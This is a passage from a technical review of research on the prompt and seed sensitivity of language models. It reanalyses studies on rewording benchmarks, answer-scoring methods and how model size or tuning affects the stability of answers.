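- Until about step 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use the preceding text.
- From then until the end, at step 143,000, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest hardly did.

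For the smallest models, predictions from runs with different random seeds differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. In larger models, the runs came to agree on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", but they differed more on rare words than they had at the start.

The largest of these models has 410M parameters, making it smaller than the smallest Qwen3 model discussed earlier and about a thousandth the size of Llama-3.1 405B. The trend cannot be reliably extrapolated to models that much larger.

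Similar predictions across training seeds also don't mean stable answers under sampling. If two versions of a model both give "yes" and "no" a 50% chance, their predictions are identical, but two sampled answers will differ half the time. If one version is certain of "yes" and the other of "no", each will repeat its own answer every time, and the two will never agree. In the first phase of training, for example, the versions made very similar predictions, but they gave every token nearly the same chance, so two sampled texts would almost never have matched.

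## Measurement choices that can reverse the result

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks before and after rewording. The larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones on MMLU but less on the other two benchmarks. The researchers conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust. But much of the MMLU result depends on measuring the loss in percentage points.

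### Synonyms and rearranged sentences

Kostić and colleagues made two altered versions of each benchmark. In one, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. In the other, the same model rearranged sentences but kept their words, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. Besides MMLU, they used SQuAD, where a model finds the answer in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA, which has open questions about 20 clinical cases. A language model grades the AMEGA answers against medical guidelines, giving up to 50 points per case. All models ran at temperature zero, with no solved examples in the prompts.

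Synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for rearranged sentences. Larger models tended to lose more from synonyms on MMLU but less on SQuAD and AMEGA. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and the loss was 0.84 on MMLU, −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA.

### A floor effect on MMLU

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right, and rewording cannot lower its score much further. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7% and lost only 0.9 points, but because it started so close to chance, the small loss is little evidence of stability. A few such models at the small end of the range can produce a strong correlation between size and accuracy loss.

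A simple model of guessing allows for this. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, which is 25% plus ¾k. If rewording makes it guess on a fraction f of the questions it knew, its accuracy falls by f × ¾k. Therefore

f = loss / (original accuracy − 25%).

The table applies this to three families.

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss from synonyms, in points | Loss as share of original accuracy | Loss as share of accuracy above 25% |
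|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | 3.5% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 11.6% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 14.7% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (3B active) | 77.2% | 8.4 | 10.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B (22B active) | 85.5% | 9.4 | 11.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13.3% | −0.3 | – | – |
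| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 12.4% | 18.4% |

Among the Llama models, each larger model loses more points of accuracy. Measured as a share of original accuracy, the loss is nearly the same for the 3B, 8B and 70B models, and measured as a share of accuracy above guessing, it is smallest for the 70B. Even without these adjustments, the Qwen3 results contradict the claim that larger models lose more, because the smallest Qwen3 model lost the most points.

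Gemma 3 fits the claim best, because its losses rise with size both in points and as a share of original accuracy. But much of the 1B model's 38.8% accuracy must come from lucky guesses, which rewording the prompt does not reduce. With those guesses excluded, the four larger Gemma models lose about the same share, between 18 and 20%. The 270M model scored well below chance, probably because many of its replies contained no valid answer, so its result can't be used to judge stability.

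The published figures for the 17 open-weight models reproduce the correlation of 0.84, which falls to 0.64 without the three models that started below 40% accuracy. Among the remaining 14, larger models tended to lose a smaller share of their accuracy above guessing (correlation −0.79). The adjustment for guessing is crude, since it assumes that models guess evenly and counts only the net loss, but the change in the correlation from strongly positive to strongly negative is too large to ignore.

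Larger models lose more points on MMLU after rewording, mainly because they start with higher scores. Still, greater size does not prevent the loss. The largest models lost about nine points, and Gemma 3 27B kept only a slightly larger share of its performance than Gemma 3 1B.

Very small models also affect the results on the other two benchmarks. SQuAD answers are scored by exact match, by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, and by similarity of meaning. The correlation between model size and loss, calculated from the published losses, is 0.22 for exact match, −0.39 for F1 and −0.56 for similarity of meaning. The exact-match correlation is positive because of Gemma 3 270M, which started with only 20.8% exact matches and lost 0.9 points. Without that model, the exact-match correlation is −0.25, so larger models tend to lose less on all three measures.

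On AMEGA, the same model has the opposite effect and strengthens the negative correlation, because it lost 4.0 of its 15.7 points. Recalculating the correlation from the losses in the paper's table gives −0.55, somewhat weaker than the reported −0.67. Without this model, the recalculated correlation weakens to −0.31.

### Changed wording and changed meaning

Replacing words with synonyms can change what a question tests. One of the paper's examples is an MMLU question about Abraham Maslow, the psychologist who proposed that some human motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The reworded version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model was instructed to keep technical terms, but here it did not. A student who knew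 the theory might still work out the answer, but the question now also tests the ability to decode an odd phrase.

Such changes reduce accuracy most in models with more knowledge, because a model that never learned a term loses nothing when the term is removed. The eight models that started at 80% or more came from five developers, yet all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, lost 9.3 points although a compressed version of it had chosen the synonyms. Similar losses would be expected if every strong model failed on the same damaged questions. Testing this would require results for each question, but the paper reports only totals.

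Another possible explanation is that models memorized the original wording. MMLU has been public since 2020, and its questions may have appeared in the models' training data. Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) also reworded MMLU questions in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, but kept the answer options identical. A reasoning model checked all the rewordings, and people reviewed about 20% of them. Across 27 open-weight models, accuracy fell by about 2% on average, far less than when synonyms also replaced words in the options.

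Cohen-Inger and colleagues found larger drops in larger and more accurate models, and interpreted them as greater dependence on the benchmark's phrasing. They acknowledged that models with low scores have less room to fall, so their comparison has the same floor effect. If larger models depended more on memorized wording, they should lose a larger share of their accuracy. In the data from Kostić and colleagues, larger models generally lose a smaller or similar share.

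The rest of the evidence on memorization is mixed. Lunardi and colleagues found that 28 of 34 models did worse on reworded MMLU questions. More models tended to do better with the original wording on older benchmarks, as expected if models had memorized the questions, but the trend was not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that rewording often turns a wrong answer into a right one, which memorization of the original cannot explain. Yet on GSM8K, the average accuracy of all 13 of their models across wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the original. Either memorization or slightly flawed paraphrases could cause this gap. It did not grow steadily with model size in the Qwen3 family.

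Rewording a benchmark's questions does not reliably show whether a model has memorized them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training on reworded test questions raised models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a programming benchmark to the level of GPT-4. A model could therefore memorize a benchmark and still do well on a reworded version.

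### Three ways to score an answer

Apparent instability can also come from how researchers decide whether a reply is correct. With likelihood scoring, the model does not write an answer. A program calculates how probable the model considers each option as a continuation of the question:

log P(option | question) = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens).

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Each token normally adds a negative number, so longer options tend to get lower totals. To correct for this, researchers often divide the total by the number of tokens or characters. Familiar phrasing also raises the total, so an unusual phrase such as "ladder of necessities" would probably get a low score even from a model that understood it.

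Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured this effect by training English and Spanish models on the same content. Under likelihood scoring, the 1B-parameter English model led by 5.3 points on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions. Dividing the likelihood scores by the number of tokens widened the lead to 8.0 points. When the two models wrote out their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The lead therefore seems to come largely from the scoring method.

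They then replaced only the correct option with whichever of up to six phrasings the model considered most probable. Accuracy rose by about 8 points at 1B and 14 points at 3B and 8B. Part of this rise was automatic, because choosing the best of several phrasings can only help the correct option. The larger gains at 3B and 8B are weak evidence of an effect of model size, since the paper's figure indicates that those models answered a harder set of questions. To make the comparison fair, Janeiro and colleagues propose giving every option its most probable phrasing.

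In rigid answer matching, the model writes a reply, and a program uses fixed rules to find the answer and compare it with the key. This can fail because the program finds no answer or finds one in an unexpected form. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open-weight models, telling each to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They compared rigid matching with grades from a large language model that agreed with human graders in 97.5% of cases.

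The table shows how many points of accuracy rigid matching took away on multiple-choice questions.

| Family | Points lost at each model size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B: 0.9; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 23.3; 70B: 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 20.8; 4B: 3.2; 8B: 7.0; 14B: 19.3; 32B: 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 | no more than 0.1 at any size |

The losses do not vary consistently with model size. From 4B upwards, larger Qwen3 models lose more, while Llama 3 70B loses far less than Llama 3 8B. But on open-ended mathematics, Llama 3 70B loses 30.4 points and the 8B model loses 5.4. Nearly all of the 32B Qwen model's loss on multiple choice occurred after the program had found an answer, probably because the model had written more than the expected letter.

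These figures show how scoring could reverse a comparison of stability, although Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used one prompt format and so did not measure stability directly. If both Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 32B wrote a bare letter under one prompt and replies like these under another, the scoring program could produce an accuracy spread of about 3 points for the 4B model and 24 for the 32B, even if neither changed its answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring by first character failed in a similar way.

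In the third method, another language model reads the question, the right answer and the reply, and judges whether the reply is correct. It can accept "fifty years" where the answer key has "50 years". The choice of scoring method matters even for a single prompt. According to Janeiro and colleagues, *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that different ways of scoring multiple-choice answers could disagree by more than ten points on the same benchmark.

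### How much instability comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from how answers are scored. They tested four open-weight models of 7B to 9B parameters and three closed models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each and greedy decoding. They used likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice questions and rule-based matching for two of the open-ended benchmarks, then scored all six benchmarks again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

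The most striking change was for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. The paper gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 cannot be that far apart, so the range is probably 1.7 points.

The scoring method changes which model looks more stable. Likelihood scoring made results much more variable for every open-weight model except Qwen2 7B, so Gemma 2 9B looked much less stable than Qwen2. With the judge, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen2 (90.3% against 85.9%) and slightly more stable. For an older model, the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points, which suggests that some early findings about Llama 2 overstated its instability.

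Hua and colleagues also ranked the models by accuracy under each template and calculated the average correlation between the rankings. The next table gives these correlations, followed by results from human graders. For each benchmark, the graders looked at one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. That model was Gemma 2 9B for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model, for the others.

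| Benchmark | Rank correlation, likelihood or rule-based scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same grade under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the rule-based program recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Rules can therefore work well if they accept every correct form of an answer. On GPQA Diamond, the rankings still changed considerably even when the judge scored the answers, so scoring was not the only source of instability.

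Hua and colleagues describe the human grades as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but on average 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On ARC-Challenge, the grade changed on seven of Gemma's 50 questions, although its accuracy on the full benchmark barely changed. The judge removed scoring errors, but the standard deviation of accuracy still could not reflect gains and losses that cancelled out.

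Judges can also be unstable. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so researchers need to separate this noise from the effect of rewording its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's instructions can reverse the ranking of the models it grades. The problem is probably less serious when the judge only has to compare a reply with a known answer. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got similar results from two different judges. Across all six benchmarks, their main judge agreed closely with the human graders, though less closely on NarrativeQA.

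Faghih and colleagues, using validated paraphrases and free-form answers, found that instability remained even when several judges had to agree on each grade. Qwen3 4B got at least two different grades across wordings on 47% of the TruthfulQA questions, and Qwen3 32B did on 26%.

Their results can also be compared with the human grades, because both studies tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA. With new instructions and unchanged questions, the answers to 12% of the 50 questions changed between right and wrong. With reworded questions, 18% changed grade, including changes between a wrong answer and no answer. The two figures are fairly close, even though Hua and colleagues emphasize the stability of models and Faghih and colleagues emphasize their instability.

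## Why models of similar size differ in stability

Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B have almost the same number of parameters, but their developers trained them on different text and tuned them in different ways. If one model family is more stable than another, comparing the finished models cannot show which of these choices is responsible. Identifying the cause requires an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the others fixed.

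### Correct answers at rising temperatures

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, raised the temperature until models stopped answering correctly. For each of five instruction-tuned models, they collected 1,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge datasets, keeping only those the model answered correctly at temperature zero. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. The breaking temperature, t, is the lowest at which fewer than half of the ten answers are correct.

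Their factual robustness score also uses the model's initial uncertainty. They measure this by the entropy, H, of the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens in the answer. H is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all ten are equally likely. In its basic form, the score is

f = (1 − H) × (t + 1) − H/(t + 1),

score = (f + 1)/(f + 2).

An answer with an entropy of 0.1 that breaks at temperature 1 has an f of 1.75 and a score of 0.73. An answer that breaks at temperature 2.0 can score at most 0.80, while one that never breaks in the tested range automatically gets 1. An average above 0.80 therefore means that some answers never broke, and the last column of the table gives the smallest possible share of such answers.

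| Model | Average score | Answers that never broke, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.761 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.812 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.855 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.935 | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 0.923 | 61% |

The larger model scores higher in both families, but Qwen2.5 3B scores higher than Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the two 3B models, 0.094, is wider than the gap between the two sizes in either family. Qwen2.5 3B still scores higher than Llama 3.1 8B in versions of the score that penalize uncertainty more heavily.

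Each model was tested on its own set of questions, which weakens the comparison. A model that knows fewer facts will tend to be tested on better-known ones, which could make it look more stable. This might favour Qwen2.5 3B over Llama 3.1 8B. It cannot explain why larger models do better within a family, because it would put them at a disadvantage.

The score may also reflect how sharp a model's probabilities are rather than its factual knowledge. Suppose one model's logits are always twice another's. Since exp(2z/T) equals exp(z/(T/2)), the sharper model behaves at temperature 2 exactly as the other does at temperature 1. Both models give the same answers at temperature zero, but the sharper one breaks down at twice the temperature.

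Instruction tuning could produce such a difference. In the ten-repetition test by Pinhanez and colleagues, the tuned version of Llama 3 8B was far more consistent than the base version. Sharper probabilities may be the reason, but the test did not measure probabilities. Fastowski and colleagues compared only tuned models, so their results cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of the original training.

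Sharpness of this kind reduces variation across seeds but not across prompts. Doubling all the token scores leaves the most probable token unchanged under every wording, so greedy answers change from one wording to another exactly as often as before. This could help explain why Qwen-2 7B, for example, was very consistent across seeds on MMLU-Pro but much less consistent across prompts.

### Choosing an answer and writing it down

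Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared eight models from three families on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying spacing, capital letters, punctuation and option labels. They determined each model's answer both from its written reply, which had to match the right answer exactly, and by likelihood scoring, which takes the permitted answer with the highest probability. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across formats, in percentage points, averaged over the tasks.

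| Model | Written reply | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 2 |

When answers are read from the written replies, stability does not improve with size in any family, and the Gemma models are by far the least stable. When the most probable answer is used instead, the largest model in each family is the most stable, and Gemma 2 9B is the most stable of all eight. Both columns cover the same models, questions and formats, so the method of reading the answer must cause the difference. Gemma's instability on these tasks seems to come mainly from how the models write their answers.

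Hua and colleagues, however, found that Gemma 2 9B looked less stable under likelihood scoring, so in both studies how stable Gemma appeared depended largely on the scoring method.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested a possible cause of format sensitivity. A new format might make a model favour one answer on every question, whatever the question is about. Write the log probability of answer y to question x under format F as

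s(x, y) + b(F, y),

where b is this general preference. A method called batch calibration takes a batch of questions in the same format and subtracts each answer's average log probability from its value on every question. Because b is the same for all the questions, it cancels out.

Batch calibration significantly reduced the accuracy spread in six of the eight models and raised average accuracy in all eight. Shifting biases toward particular answers therefore seem to cause part of the instability, at least in those six. The correction works badly when one answer is correct more often than the others, because it removes this real difference along with the model's bias. When 90% of the examples in each task had the same right answer, batch calibration lost more performance than any other method tested.

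Accuracy leaves much of the difference in stability between models unexplained. On ten of the tasks, Qwen2.5 7B and the closed model GPT-4.1 had similar accuracies, 60.5% and 62.4%, but their accuracy spreads averaged 19.0 and 3.2 points. DeepSeek-V3 (671B total parameters, 37B active) had an accuracy of 74.1% and a spread of 4.5 points. Seleznyov and colleagues take the small spreads of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that scale improves stability, but the models also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

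### Four models with the same instruction data

Tuning base models from different families on the same data removes part of the difference between the families. Sadrieh did this with Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B. He trained ten versions of each on up to 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, which covered task types absent from the training data. Each test dataset had five to 15 human-written prompt templates.

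Sadrieh distinguishes two kinds of variation. Local variance concerns a single question. If a model's scores on it under k templates are s₁ to sₖ, with an average of s̄, the local variance is

(1/k) × Σ (sₗ − s̄)².

He averages this over the questions the model answers well under at least one template, so that repeated failure does not count as stability. He measures global variance as the gap between the model's average scores on a whole dataset under the best and worst templates. If a model answers one half of a dataset correctly under one template and only the other half under a second, the global gap is zero and the local variance is 0.25, the highest possible value.

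The next table shows each model's published results, averaged over its ten versions. Written replies are scored from 0 to 1 by how much they overlap with the reference answer. A ranked answer scores 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Local variance, written | Global gap, written | Local variance, ranked | Global gap, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
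| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.111 | 0.287 | 0.163 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.217 | 0.148 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.115 | 0.225 | 0.064 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.033 | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.070 |

On written replies, the small models have about 3.5 times the local variance of the large ones. The global gap narrows with size for Llama but widens for Qwen. Sadrieh bases his main conclusions on these results because users receive written replies, not rankings.

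The results for the ranked answers are almost the opposite. The global gap now widens with size for Llama and narrows for Qwen. Local variance falls by only about 10% with size, but is about 2.5 times as high for Llama as for Qwen. Accuracy on the ranked answers averaged only 48 to 55%, compared with roughly 40% for guessing, so Qwen's low variance may partly come from a fixed preference for certain options. Even so, neither the large benefit of size nor the opposite trends in the two families can be a general property of these models.

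Results are also mixed for models that read images. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model's scores varied less than the smaller one's (2.6 versus 7.1 points), but the larger Gemma 3 model's scores varied more (5.9 versus 3.9).

Sadrieh's models differed in training method as well as size. He trained all the parameters of the two small models but used LoRA for the 8B models, which trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. He also adapted the output layer of Llama 3.1 8B but not that of Qwen3 8B. He suspects that this difference in the output layer is why Qwen3 8B behaved unusually, and advises caution about its results.

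The result for Qwen was less pronounced in the companion paper, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, in which Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tuned the same four models with one template per dataset. The global gaps for the two Qwen sizes were similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. Llama 3.1 8B was considerably less sensitive to the template than Qwen3 8B.

Before tuning, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.434, while Llama 3.1 8B scored below 0.1, largely because it did not follow the prompt format. After tuning on the same data, their averages were almost equal, at 0.634 and 0.639 respectively, but the models still differed in stability. That difference could come from their original training or design, or from how the researchers applied LoRA.

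### Training methods compared with size

Comparisons between versions of one model are cleaner because every version starts from the same parameters. In one series, Sadrieh changed only the number of templates per training dataset. Using all the templates, 6.3 on average, instead of one reduced local variance on written replies from 0.149 to 0.114 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.133 to 0.119 for Qwen3 0.6B. More templates also meant more training steps, but Sadrieh and Štefánik found that a single-template model given the extra steps still performed worse.

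He also found that different templates often shift a model's parameters in different directions. For 57% of the parameters of Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates led to changes of opposite sign. His method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest fifth of the changes from each template. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction.

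Prompt-TIES cut local variance on written replies from 0.119 to 0.067 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.111 to 0.056 for Qwen3 0.6B, compared with training on the same kind of batches without it. On ranked answers, the variance fell much less, from 0.170 to 0.151 for Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 for Qwen. On written replies from the 8B models, the method helped Llama somewhat but did not help Qwen. Sadrieh suggests that it does not combine well with LoRA.

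Size affects local variance on written replies more than training does. The steadiest small version, at 0.056, varies more than the least steady 8B version, at 0.038. For the global gap, training matters at least as much as size. The gap for Llama 3.2 1B ranged from 0.20 to 0.36 depending on the training method, while the average gaps of the two Llama sizes differ by 0.07. The 1B version with the narrowest gap was trained to form similar internal representations of differently worded versions of a question. Its gap was narrower than those of seven of the ten 8B versions.

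The significance tests resample the test questions but not the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training. Sadrieh and Štefánik also report that, whatever the method, the difference between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57% of performance.

Training on varied prompts does not always make a model more stable. Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA to train their eight models on varied formats and compared them with the original models given two solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose, but the spread fell significantly in only one model and rose in another. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) reports that training on varied prompts substantially improved stability on one task, labelling table columns.

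### Distillation and instruction tuning

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked five small models 200 questions from each of three medical benchmarks, at temperature zero. Each question appeared in five styles, including formal language, plain language and an instruction to answer as a physician. Consistency is the share of a question's five answers that match the most common one, and accuracy is the share of questions for which the most common answer is correct.

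| Model | MedQA: consistency | Accuracy | MedMCQA: consistency | Accuracy | PubMedQA: consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.8% | 40.0% | 85.1% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.6% | 49.0% | 77.4% | 55.5% | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 69.8% | 48.0% | 73.0% | 53.0% | 83.0% | 48.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.0% | 45.0% | 81.2% | 45.5% | 82.5% | 42.5% |
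| Meditron 7B | 76.1% | 30.0% | 76.2% | 33.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Hariprasad concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent. Among the four instruction-tuned models (all except Meditron), the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent, with a rank correlation of −0.8 on each benchmark. Four models are too few for this to be statistically significant. Most of the accuracies are also below 50%, where a model can easily be consistent by repeating its mistakes.

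On MedQA, Gemma 2 2B gave the same answer in all five prompt styles to 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy on these questions was therefore 39%, about the same as its overall accuracy of 40%, so a doctor who rephrased a question and got the same answer again would have learned almost nothing about whether it was correct.

Unreadable replies account for some of the differences. The program found no valid answer in 10.5% of Phi-3 Mini's MedQA replies and 2.1% of Gemma's. Even if all of Phi-3 Mini's unreadable replies had matched its most common answer, its consistency would have risen only to about 80%, well below Gemma's.

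Hariprasad suggests that distillation explains Gemma's consistent errors. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger model's predictions, so it could inherit fixed response patterns that don't suit medical questions. But Meta also used distillation to build Llama 3.2 3B, which was less consistent and more accurate than Gemma, so distillation alone does not produce Gemma's pattern. Testing its effect would require two small models that differ only in whether they were distilled.

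The results for Meditron do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning either. Meditron is a version of Llama 2 further trained on medical text but not instruction-tuned, and 99% of its PubMedQA replies contained no valid answer. The other four models differ from it in much more than instruction tuning. Hariprasad suggests instruction-tuning Meditron itself as a next step, which would be a fairer test.

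Comparing a base model with its tuned version comes closer to isolating the effect of tuning, because both share the same original training. Tuning nearly always improved stability in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, but not in the tests by Chatterjee and colleagues. Each developer uses its own combination of examples, prompt formats and training methods, so even these comparisons do not show which part of the tuning changes stability.
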